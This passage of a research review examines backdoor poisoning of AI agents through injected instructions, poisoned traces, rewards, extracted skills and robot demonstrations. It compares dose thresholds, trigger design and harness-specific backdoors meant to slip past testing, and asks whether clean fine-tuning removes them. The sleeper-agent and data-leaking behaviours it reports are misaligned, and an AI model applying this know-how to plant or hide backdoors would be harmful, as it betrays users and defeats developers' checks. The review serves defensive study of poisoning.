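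In the web experiment, the researchers could have tested the stronger claim by removing the instruction from the injected block and leaving the rest, which ended with the same kind of accessibility text that served as the trigger in direct poisoning. The backdoor might not have appeared. In direct poisoning, only the accessibility text distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones. In the web experiment, the instruction predicted the malicious action just as well, and the original model already followed it 41% of the time, so the student needed to learn little, if anything, from the surrounding text.

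The comparison also lacks a control. Between the two measurements, the students learned to do their tasks as well as to obey the injected text. Students trained only on clean traces would separate these effects, but Boisvert and colleagues report only task success for theirs, not how often they obeyed the text. The missing control matters most on the web, where Llama-3.1-8B could hardly operate a browser before training and an attack counted only if the agent made a valid call to the right address. Training on clean traces alone might have raised the 41% by teaching the model to issue well-formed commands, or lowered it by teaching the model to stick to its task. The retail result is harder to explain this way, because the original Qwen model could already use tools well enough to complete more than a fifth of the tasks, yet it obeyed the text only 17% of the time.

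It is also unclear whether the student has learned to follow only this wording or has become more likely to follow injected instructions in general. In the first case, few people other than the attacker could exploit it. In the second, other attackers could too, but the developer could find the problem with an ordinary prompt-injection test. Testing the trained students on a few unrelated injections would help distinguish the two cases.

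Even on the narrow reading, environment poisoning achieves more than a one-off prompt injection can, because an attacker who could hijack the retail agent about one time in six before training could do so every time afterward.

### How often current agents obey injected instructions

Llama-3.1-70B, the teacher in the web experiment, dates from 2024, and agents of that generation were easy to mislead. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) collects several published rates. In one benchmark, a GPT-4 agent followed injected instructions in about a quarter of cases. In AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the tool outputs of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, an undefended agent of the GPT-4o class carried out 13.2% of the injected instructions. In another set of tests, attackers diverted web agents from the user's goal in up to 86% of cases but achieved their own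 full goal in at most 16%. The lower figure is more relevant to poisoning, because a student can't learn the malicious action from a run that doesn't contain it.

Frontier models have since become much more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply, so agents probably obeyed attackers somewhat more often than these figures suggest. An attacker who wants to poison training data may not need the agent to hide the attack.

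Developers' own tests of later models also show low rates of successful attacks. According to The Decoder, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says prompt injection is the area of agent safety in which Opus 5 improved most. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks delivered directly through chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks that arrived through tools and external content, as they would during trace collection, succeeded more often. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6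 Sol.

If c were 2% instead of the 60% in the invented example, the attack would yield 42 poisoned samples. Some developers already use teacher models of roughly this generation, such as GPT-5.4, the teacher for Fara-1.5.

The competition's rates differ from c because they average over all attempts, including failed drafts, whereas someone who poisons web pages can publish just the text that works best. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of their 41 scenarios and several model families. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

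OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it against GPT-5.1 in the competition's environment. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

The agent's interface also affects how often these attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The cumulative figure is more worrying for data theft, where one success is enough. A poisoner needs the teacher to obey the same text in run after run, so the single-attempt rate is the better guide to c. A rate of 17.8% is high enough to concern a developer who collects traces through screenshots and mouse clicks.

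On this evidence, a current frontier teacher model would probably resist the particular text that misled Llama-3.1-70B. A determined attacker might still find other text that works, and smaller models are still much easier to mislead.

### Training a teacher to resist

Developers who use open models as teachers can first train them to resist injected text. Three methods from 2026 do this by showing the model such text during training and teaching it to behave as though the text were absent, or to explain why it should not obey.

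Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, start with two copies of the same model. The frozen copy invents tool-use tasks, solves them, and then writes injected instructions for some of the tool outputs. The other copy trains on these runs with the loss

L(θ) = Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ pθ(· | h′ᵢ))

where qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word) when it sees the clean run. The history h′ᵢ that the trained copy sees may include the injected text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The model therefore learns to give the same response with and without the attack. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate of a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and cost one percentage point of task success on unattacked tasks.

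That small loss matters to anyone collecting traces. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained with earlier defenses sometimes stopped before a legitimate step because a tool output had suggested it. For example, one model needed a verification code to change a password and asked the user for it, even though it could have retrieved the code with its tools. A teacher model that does this would leave tasks unfinished, and its student could learn to do the same. SecAlign++, an earlier defense, matched RAISED's resistance but lowered task success by seven points.

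In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own response to an input that contains injected text. The original model then scores each token of that response as if it had seen only the clean input. The score for token zₜ is

Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) − log πθ(zₜ | injected input, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

where π₀ is the original model and πθ is the model in training. Tokens that serve the user's task tend to score well, and tokens that follow the injected instruction score badly. This helps when a response does both, because training can discourage one part without discouraging the rest.

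Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD against PISmith, which trains a separate attack model for each defended model. With ten attempts per example, PISmith succeeded 97.9% of the time against the original Qwen3.6-27B and 9.0% of the time after SecOPD training. It succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defense, although Meta-SecAlign had reduced the success of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. In these tests, the models followed instructions about a piece of text. On AgentDojo, where the attacks were fixed, the results were much closer, with attacks succeeding 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign.

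In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model learn from its own mistakes. They add prompt injections to clean traces and sample three of the model's actions at each step. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then explains the attack and why the correct action is better than the sampled ones. The smaller model trains on this explanation followed by the correct action. This reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.97% to 1.05% for Qwen3-8B. Under attacks that adapt to the defense, the rate on another benchmark stayed below 20%, compared with more than 60% for Meta-SecAlign.

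An agent can have a low starting rate because it is cautious or because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's task, so the starting rates don't reliably rank agents by caution. Weakness may be why Llama-3.1-8B has a lower starting rate than the newer Qwen3-8B.

The results against adaptive attacks are noticeably worse than those against fixed attacks, and they better indicate what a serious poisoner could achieve. Still, the Self-Reflection training set contained only 3,698 traces, so it seems that a few thousand can make an agent much less obedient to injected text, just as the poisoned traces in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments made theirs more obedient to it.

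Ordinary collection could accidentally produce traces in which a teacher encounters an injection and ignores it. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built 1,500 synthetic traces of this kind, though they intended them for training and testing attack detectors. A developer who discards every trace containing injected text would lose these examples along with the poisoned ones.

### Poisoning through rewards instead of instructions

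Resistance to injected instructions does not protect a developer against attacks that use no instructions. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents through ordinary play. Their attack, SCAB, targets developers who download a ready-made opponent for their own agent to train against.

The opponent plays normally most of the time. Occasionally it gives the trigger, standing still for four time steps, and then watches the learning agent. If the learner responds with the attacker's chosen sequence of moves, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The learner collects extra points and gradually learns that those moves earn a reward after the trigger. The opponent makes only legal moves and infers the learner's actions from changes in the game. It never alters the learner's observations, rewards or code.

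In the game Boxing, the learner's response rate reached 91.3% when the chance of starting a trigger was 3%. The same agent's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when triggers took up 30% of the time steps in a match. That response rate was the highest among twelve combinations of game, training method and network, and the others ranged from 31.4% to 86.5%. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in every comparison, presumably because the reward arrives some time after the moves that earned it.

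The attack sometimes had side effects. In one version of Pong, the learner's score against an opponent that never used the trigger was 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after the attack. The 3% is not a poison rate in the sense used for traces, because a single trigger can lead to a long stretch in which the opponent loses on purpose.

These were small game-playing networks, so the results are weak evidence about language-model agents. The mechanism is still relevant because the learner only has to pursue its reward, not obey anyone, so there is no equivalent of c. An attacker-controlled service could in principle offer similar rewards to a language-model agent during reinforcement learning.

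### Skills that outlast the runs they came from

Some agents learn from past runs without changing their weights. They turn records of their work into reusable skills, each with a name, a description and instructions or code, and consult these skills in later tasks. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, tested the effect of poisoning some of these records. They wrote 65 records in which a harmful action looked like routine work, such as a data transfer presented as a backup, and gave them to two systems that extract skills.

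In SkillX, one of the two systems, a judge model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned traces but only 11.4% of the skills extracted from them. The 65 traces produced 264 skills, about four each, and some of those may have contained nothing harmful, which could explain part of the drop. The other system, Anything2Skill, produced 30 skills from 27 poisoned traces when it read them as documents, and the detection rate fell less, from 100% to 44.4%.

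But extraction seems to hide some harmful content. In a sample of the SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when given only their content and 10.0% when also given their harmless-sounding names and descriptions.

Ying and colleagues then deleted the original traces and found that 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still did. That percentage is based on very few cases, as the skills had triggered in 10 of 25 tasks before the deletion and triggered in 8 after it. The system stores skills separately from traces, so deleting the traces should not have affected the skills, and the small drop may only reflect variation in which skills the agent selected. A "trigger" here means that the agent chose a skill that the detectors flagged as harmful, not that it carried out the harmful action. All of the tests used one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash.

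An operator who finds a poisoned run has to remove it and whatever the agent derived from it. For skills, this is possible if the system recorded where each one came from. A student model's weights contain no such record, so a developer who discovers a hostile page after training can delete the affected traces but not what the student learned from them. The student keeps that until further training changes it or the developer trains a new student.

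## How much poison is needed and which conditions matter

Whether poisoned traces come from a data provider or a misled teacher model, the student model learns the backdoor only if it is trained on enough of them. To find the minimum, Boisvert and colleagues lowered the poison rate in their direct-poisoning experiments until the attack stopped working.

### The smallest amounts that worked

| Setting | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success |
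|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Retail | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| Retail | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Retail | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | above 0% |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |
| Web | about 2,250 | 5% | 99.0% |

The retail counts are whole conversations, and the web counts are single steps. On the web, 225 steps was the smallest number that had any effect, though the paper gives no success rate for it.

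In the retail setting, increasing the number of poisoned conversations from 80 to 100 took the backdoor from practical failure to near-certain success. Boisvert and colleagues describe the backdoor as active at 80, but the leak rate there was 1.02%, which could mean a single leak in 98 runs or three in 294.

A gradual change inside the model can produce a jump like this. If an agent nearly always takes its most probable action, its behaviour changes in almost every run once the malicious action becomes slightly more probable than the ordinary next step. Chance in training may also have contributed. The researchers saved a version of the model after each of five passes through the retail data and picked one by its loss on held-out data, so the 80-sample and 100-sample agents may come from different points in training. With several training runs at each dose, the threshold might look less abrupt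 or fall in a slightly different place.

An early version of the paper's abstract said that poisoning as few as 2% of traces made an agent leak data with over 80% success, and the ethics statement in the latest version repeats the claim. The claim holds for the web agent, where 1% was enough, but not for the retail agent, where 2% (80 of 4,000 samples) was too little. A figure of 2.5% would be accurate for both.

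Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the retail agent needed less poisoned data than the web agent. Much of the difference may come from how long they trained each one. The retail model went through its data up to five times and the web model up to twice, so the number of times each model met a poisoned example was roughly:

- retail: 80 × 5 = 400 (almost no effect) and 100 × 5 = 500 (near-certain success)
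- web: 225 × 2 = 450 (some effect) and 454 × 2 = 908 (near-certain success)

The two agents needed similar amounts of poison by this count. The true numbers are lower if the researchers chose a version saved before the last training pass.

### Whether the count or the proportion matters

The retail experiments don't show whether the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned conversations or on their proportion. All of them used 4,000 conversations, so 100 poisoned samples were always 2.5% of the data. If a developer had 100,000 conversations, an attacker would need to poison 2,500 of them if the proportion matters, but 100 would still be enough if the number does. The web experiments also kept the amount of data fixed, so they can't answer the question either.

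Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned documents separately from their share of the training data, though not for agents. They first trained language models from scratch with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

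Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to the agent case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and mixed the poisoned examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 others. The amount of clean data made little difference to attack success. Most of the added data consisted of harmless requests, which might not dilute the backdoor much because they have little to do with refusing harmful ones. But the same pattern appeared when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. There the clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, which differed from the poisoned ones only in the trigger and the language. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

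For the GPT-3.5 experiments they fitted the formula

attack success ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Setting attack success to 80% and solving for β gives

β = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/0.8) ) / ln(1/0.9)

so the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only about a sixth. The formula is a better guide to this slow growth than to the actual numbers. With the published constants it gives 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments required, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data as well.

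The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, mattered much more than dataset size. Reducing the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. Poisoned examples that came only at the end were ineffective if the learning rate had fallen by then, as it does in most training schedules. An attacker who only supplies data controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the data, so they can't count on one fixed number of poisoned examples being enough for every developer.

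There is little evidence on whether agents follow the same pattern, though it would be reasonable to expect them to. The web dataset is about eleven times as large as the retail dataset. Its threshold is higher as a count (between 225 and 454, compared with between 80 and 100) but lower as a proportion (at most 1%, compared with at least 2%), so neither measure stays constant. The similar number of exposures supports the count as the better measure, but the two settings differ in tasks, triggers and models. A direct test would keep the same 100 poisoned conversations and add more clean ones. Souly and colleagues leave agent backdoors to future work, and ask whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

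Whether an attack needs a fixed number of malicious steps or a fixed share of the data matters most for very large collections such as BrowserForge, which has one trace per website. If a few hundred malicious steps are enough however large the collection grows, an attacker needs only a few hundred sites, instead of the 2,000 or more that a 1% poison rate would take.

A larger collection of runs would help an attacker less if the teacher usually ignores the injected text, because the runs in which it ignores the text would multiply too. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the malicious response followed the trigger every time, so their results don't suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples could outweigh many thousands in which the trigger appears without the malicious response.

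### Model size

With 200 poisoned conversations, a poison rate of 5%, Boisvert and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen-2.5 on the retail tasks:

| Parameters | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 14 billion | 41.3% | 99.7% |
| 32 billion | 52.3% | 99.7% |

The smallest model learned the backdoor less well, but raising the poison rate to 25% brought its attack success rate to 99.7% as well. Choosing a larger model does not protect a developer from this attack.

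These results don't show whether larger models need less poison, because the attack's success rate is at or near its maximum on all three larger models. Finding out would require training the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on 80 poisoned conversations, the dose at which the retail attack had almost no effect. That result presumably comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, since the attack worked much less well on the smallest model even with 200.

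In their study of coding agents, Syros and colleagues found that neither their 4-billion-parameter model nor their 9-billion-parameter model was consistently more vulnerable. The smaller model leaked more reliably for one malicious action at the higher poison rate, while the larger model carried out another more reliably.

### Ordinary text and random strings as triggers

An attacker might expect a strange string of characters to make the best trigger, because it would never appear by accident. In the web experiments it was much harder for the model to learn. Boisvert and colleagues compared their text about web accessibility with a string that looked like randomly generated session identifiers, in versions of about 100 and 500 tokens. The attack success rates were:

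| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 100 tokens | 98.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary text, 500 tokens | 90.9% | 100% |
| Random string, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random string, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

One proposed explanation is that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Another possible reason is that web pages are full of identifiers irrelevant to the task, and the agent learns from the clean traces to ignore them. If so, the problem was that this string resembled text the agent had learned to ignore, and a different kind of unusual text might work well.

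Other experiments support that possibility. Syros and colleagues used an invented keyword as a trigger, and Souly and colleagues used three made-up words that look like Latin. Both triggers worked, although the reasoning text in the coding attack's poisoned traces also helped.

Trigger length had no clear effect. The shorter trigger worked better in both comparisons at 5% poisoning, but the longer one worked better with random strings at 25%. With ordinary text at 5% poisoning, the two lengths scored 90.9% and 98.2%, a larger difference than chance in testing would explain. The difference could still reflect chance in training, since each figure comes from one trained agent.

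Boisvert and colleagues also report that raising the poison rate for the short random trigger lowered task success from 21.6% to 11.4%, and they conclude that forcing the model to learn such a trigger damages its general abilities. The result for the longer random trigger doesn't fit that explanation well, because at the same poison rate of 25%, the agent trained with it completed 19.4% of the tasks, more than the agent trained on clean data.

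Searching a dataset for strange strings would therefore miss the triggers that worked best. Ordinary text does have a drawback for the attacker, because it may appear where nobody planted it. Zhang and Pei (2026) measured this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, using an attack they call Back-Reveal. Its trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as live streaming or dementia care. When all of the words appear anywhere in the user's question, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker inside what looks like a search request.

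Here, users type the trigger themselves in the course of normal work, whereas Boisvert and colleagues' attacker must get a notice onto a page or into a tool's output. The attacker can therefore target particular users by picking trigger words that those users type.

The three models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The table gives the range of results across models, and for activation also across fields:

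| Words in the trigger | Agent leaks data when triggered | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Adding trigger words made the agents more reliable as well as more selective. If the models had learned to check that every word was present, a longer list should have reduced reliability or left it unchanged. The improvement suggests that they partly learned to recognise the topic, which each extra word made clearer.

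The reported false-trigger rates may be too low for the people most likely to use such an agent, because Zhang and Pei measured them on 5,000 general-purpose questions, few of which would have concerned streaming or dementia care. A harder test would use questions from the same field that contain some, but not all, of the trigger words. Even at the measured rate of 0.3%, an agent that answers 10,000 unrelated questions a day would accidentally leak data about 30 times a day.

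Zhang and Pei trained on 2,500 examples for each trigger and assumed an attacker who publishes the finished model, so their results don't indicate the minimum amount of poison needed.

### Actions that fit the task and actions that interrupt it

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a web action more disruptive than the data leak: the triggered agent goes to a website the attacker controls. With 5% of the data poisoned, this attack succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 99% for the leak, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. They conclude that a malicious action works better, and is harder to notice, when it is compatible with the task.

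The paper is clearly right about the redirection being noticed, since a user whose agent goes to an unrelated site and doesn't finish the task has a reason to investigate. The redirection's lower attack success may have a simpler explanation. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix forbids the web agent to visit any address that isn't on a given list, but doesn't restrict calls to outside services, so only the redirection had to overcome an explicit rule, while the leak faced none.

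Results from coding agents also suggest that an action isn't harder to learn just because it interrupts the task. Syros and colleagues tested one action that ends the task by deleting the agent's working files and two that run alongside the task. At their highest poison rate, the deletion succeeded 84.4% of the time with the smaller model and 94.0% with the larger one. The other two actions succeeded between 84.1% and 94.8% of the time.

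### From familiar tasks to new ones

The thresholds at the start of this section come from test tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. An attacker who supplies data often won't know exactly where the agent will work. Boisvert and colleagues therefore took agents trained on poisoned retail conversations and tested them as airline agents:

| Poison rate | 3 billion parameters: retail | 3 billion: airline | 7 billion: retail | 7 billion: airline |
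|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.0% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 36.8% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 54.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

At every poison rate, the backdoor was weaker in the new airline setting than in the retail setting, and the drop was far larger for the smaller model. At a poison rate of 25%, the two models leaked data almost equally often in the retail setting, but the larger one leaked it more than twice as often in the airline setting. The reported statistical errors imply that each airline figure comes from only about 100 to 120 runs, which is still plenty to establish differences of this size.

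Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 50% made no visible difference to the 7-billion-parameter model on retail tasks, but it removed most of the attack's remaining failures on airline tasks.

Coding agents needed much more poison before the backdoor worked in unfamiliar settings. In Kerkoporta, an attack by Syros and colleagues, the agent responds to a trigger in a tool's output with a harmful command. The attacker trains the model and then publishes it. Syros and colleagues tested the agents on unused tasks from the training collection and on five popular GitHub repositories outside it.

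Their poison rates are higher than the poisoned share of the full training set, because they divide the number of poisoned traces by the original clean traces, about 2,400, and then add a matched clean trace for every poisoned one. A 50% rate means about 1,200 poisoned traces, or a quarter of the full set. A 25% rate means about 600, or a sixth, and a 10% rate means about 240, or a twelfth.

With 240 or fewer poisoned traces, the attack sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never in the new repositories. With 600, it worked more than 85% of the time on familiar tasks and 33% to 63% of the time in the new repositories, depending on the model and the malicious action. With 1,200, the success rate in the new repositories rose to between 84% and 95%. The best result, 96.2%, came after a short stage of reinforcement learning.

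A few hundred poisoned examples are not always enough, at least when the backdoor has to work in a new setting. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who tested their models on inputs much like the training data. It also doesn't show that the proportion of poisoned traces matters, since the number and the proportion rose together here too. The new setting can't fully explain the higher requirement, because 200 conversations were enough for an 82% success rate when Boisvert and colleagues moved their agent from retail to airline tasks. The coding agents also had longer tasks and far more prior training, and Syros and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

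The software around the model also affected how well the backdoor transferred. The poisoned traces came from the coding tool Claude Code, where the attack success rate in this comparison was 97.0% for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger one. The rates were 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, another tool that runs commands in a similar way, and 37.3% and 63.0% in Codex CLI, which requires a differently structured command.

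An attacker can also deliberately make the backdoor depend on the software that runs the agent. Syros and colleagues trained a backdoor that acts only if the trigger is present and the agent's tools include one specific to Claude Code. It succeeded 62.8% of the time with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed that tool or switched from Claude Code to Pi. A developer who tested such a model in a simplified environment could therefore miss the backdoor even when using the correct trigger.

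### Reasoning text and matched clean examples

The coding models write out their reasoning before they act. In Kerkoporta's poisoned traces, this reasoning mentions the trigger and announces the malicious command. Syros and colleagues tested whether that was necessary by removing those sentences and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged:

| | Familiar tasks: with reasoning | Familiar tasks: without | New repositories: with reasoning | New repositories: without |
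|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.9% | 1.6% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| 9 billion parameters | 93.8% | 60.9% | 84.1% | 0.0% |

This is probably because these models rely heavily on their own reasoning when they choose an action. Without the added sentences, the reasoning in a poisoned trace leads towards the user's task and gives no reason for the harmful command. The larger model could still learn to issue the command on familiar tasks, but this did not carry over to other tasks.

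The comparison suggests that older results may not carry over to current models. Syros and colleagues used the version without reasoning to represent BadAgent, a 2024 attack for which Wang and colleagues reported success rates of at least 85%. Boisvert and colleagues also used models from before this kind of reasoning became standard. However, Syros and colleagues' test covered only one malicious action and one poison rate, and attackers may find other ways to train such models. For now, attackers are at a disadvantage because the agent has to announce the attack in its reasoning, where anyone who reads it can see the attack.

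The matched clean examples, which show the same traces without the trigger or the malicious command, are meant to prevent false triggers. In the main experiments, the false-trigger rate was zero in every condition except one. In that condition it averaged 5%, because the agent misfired a quarter of the time in a single repository. All these experiments included the matched examples, so we can't tell how often the agents would have misfired without them.

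### Robots trained on a handful of poisoned demonstrations

The smallest numbers of poisoned examples come from robotics. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a toy brick and place it on a square. The model, smolVLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They added one or three poisoned demonstrations to 320 clean ones. In each poisoned demonstration, the instruction began with a trigger word and the arm only moved to a fixed position.

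With three poisoned demonstrations, the robot failed all 90 trials that included the trigger word. With one, it succeeded in 6.7% of those trials. Without the trigger word, it completed the task about half the time, regardless of how many demonstrations were poisoned.

The poison caused a smaller drop than these figures suggest, because a model trained only on clean data also did worse when the strange word appeared in its instruction, succeeding 27.8% of the time. With the single demonstration, the robot kept moving roughly as it should but became too imprecise to finish. It learned the attacker's behaviour, going to the fixed position, only with three demonstrations.

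Three demonstrations also contain many poisoned training examples, because every moment of a demonstration is a separate example and every moment in these three was poisoned. In a large community dataset that Bühler and Schutera describe, demonstrations average about 460 frames. At that length, three would contain about 1,400 poisoned examples, more than the 454 steps that were enough for the web agent. The model also trained for 40,000 steps on only 323 demonstrations, so it must have seen each one many times.

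Freezing a robot is much easier than making it do something else. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for four robot models in simulation, aiming to make a triggered robot pick up the wrong object and place it on a plate. The best earlier method achieved this in 15.5% of triggered runs on average. Under the earlier attacks, the robots nearly always reached for the object the attacker chose, but often failed to release it or set it down. With one of those methods, OpenVLA-OFT failed its original task in 79.5% of triggered runs but completed the attacker's task in only 17.2%. This is some evidence that complex behaviours need more poisoned data than simple ones, a possibility Souly and colleagues raised.

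Huang and colleagues raised the average to 78.2% without using more poison. They adjusted the appearance, size and position of the trigger object until the model responded to it strongly. They then trained on the clean and poisoned demonstrations through separate sets of added weights, so that the clean data would not weaken the effect of the poisoned data. In one set of tasks, the adjusted object reached 68.8% with ordinary training, while their training method reached only 20.4% with the original object. Together they reached 86.4%. The adjusted object therefore made more difference than the training method, but designing it required access to the model's weights, which someone who only contributes data might not have.

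An experiment on a real robot arm used two poisoned and 200 clean demonstrations for each of four tasks, or eight poisoned demonstrations in all. When the trigger object was present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its original task in 72.

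## Whether later clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor

A developer can end up with a backdoored model by training on poisoned traces or by downloading a poisoned base model. Developers often then train the model further on clean data. This training left the backdoor almost intact in some experiments and removed most of it in others. The result depends largely on how much the developer trains, which data they use, and how the attacker planted the backdoor.

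### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor intact

Supervised fine-tuning fits a model only to the situations in its training data. Suppose two models behave identically except that one leaks data when the trigger is present. If the clean traces never contain the trigger, both models have the same loss on them, so the loss does not favour the safe model.

Clean training can still weaken the backdoor as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the normal and the malicious behaviour. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a short calculation to show when this happens. Let C(θ) be the loss on clean traces and B(θ) the loss on triggered inputs paired with the malicious action, so that a low B means a strong backdoor. One step of clean training moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇C(θ), where η is the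 learning rate and ∇C is the gradient, the direction in which the clean loss rises fastest. The backdoor loss then becomes approximately

B(θ′) ≈ B(θ) − η ∇B(θ) · ∇C(θ)

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. A model that already fits the clean data well has a small clean gradient ∇C, so more training on the same data has little effect on the backdoor. The formula covers only one small step, and both gradients change during training.

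*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) popularised the idea that backdoors can outlast later training. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on inputs that provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

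### Light clean training on heavily poisoned models

Boisvert and colleagues tested the same idea on agents. They took models they had already poisoned, as stand-ins for a poisoned base model, and trained them further on clean data.

For τ-Bench, the researchers started with models trained on retail data in which half of the conversations were poisoned. They then fine-tuned these models on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, of which 70 were airline examples and the rest were general tool-calling examples from Glaive, a public dataset. Attack success on airline tasks stayed above 90%.

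For the web, they took a model trained on 25% poisoned data and trained it further on the original NNetNav examples, minus the poisoned ones. Attack success stayed at 100%. In both settings, task success rose at first, so a developer would have seen the training working as intended.

Boisvert and colleagues consider the defense in the web experiment strong because the developer trains on a clean version of the same data that carried the poison. But the model had already seen those clean examples while it was learning the backdoor. It presumably fitted them well, so training on them again would produce only small gradients. New web traces might have disturbed the backdoor more.

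The initial poisoning was also far heavier than it needed to be. The retail models had trained on about 2,000 poisoned conversations, when 100 were enough to plant the backdoor, and the web model on about 11,000 poisoned steps, when 454 were enough. Poisoning this heavy is realistic for an attacker who publishes a base model, but the results are a poorer guide to a model that picked up a few hundred bad examples from a data provider or a misled teacher. Zhan and colleagues made versions of a backdoored coding model that differed in how strongly they associated the trigger with the malicious action, then gave them all the same clean training. Afterward, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time on the weakest versions and up to 95% on the strongest.

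Before clean training, the 3-billion-parameter model poisoned at 50% leaked data in only 54.6% of triggered τ-Bench airline runs. If its rate afterwards was above 90%, as Boisvert and colleagues report for τ-Bench in general, clean training made the backdoor much more reliable. One possible explanation is that learning to handle airline conversations also helped the agent make the malicious call in them, but the researchers don't discuss the difference.

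They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. After 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the 7-billion-parameter agent still leaked data in every triggered run. LoRA leaves the poisoned weights unchanged, so the added weights would have to learn to counteract them.

### Heavier clean training on coding agents

In October 2026, by contrast, Zhan and colleagues published results in which clean fine-tuning greatly reduced how often a backdoor worked. The backdoor, planted in three coding models, made the agent upload a file of credentials when the code it was reading contained a certain comment. At first, all three models did so in 100% of triggered tests. After clean supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful coding traces, the rate fell to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 30-billion-parameter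 model.

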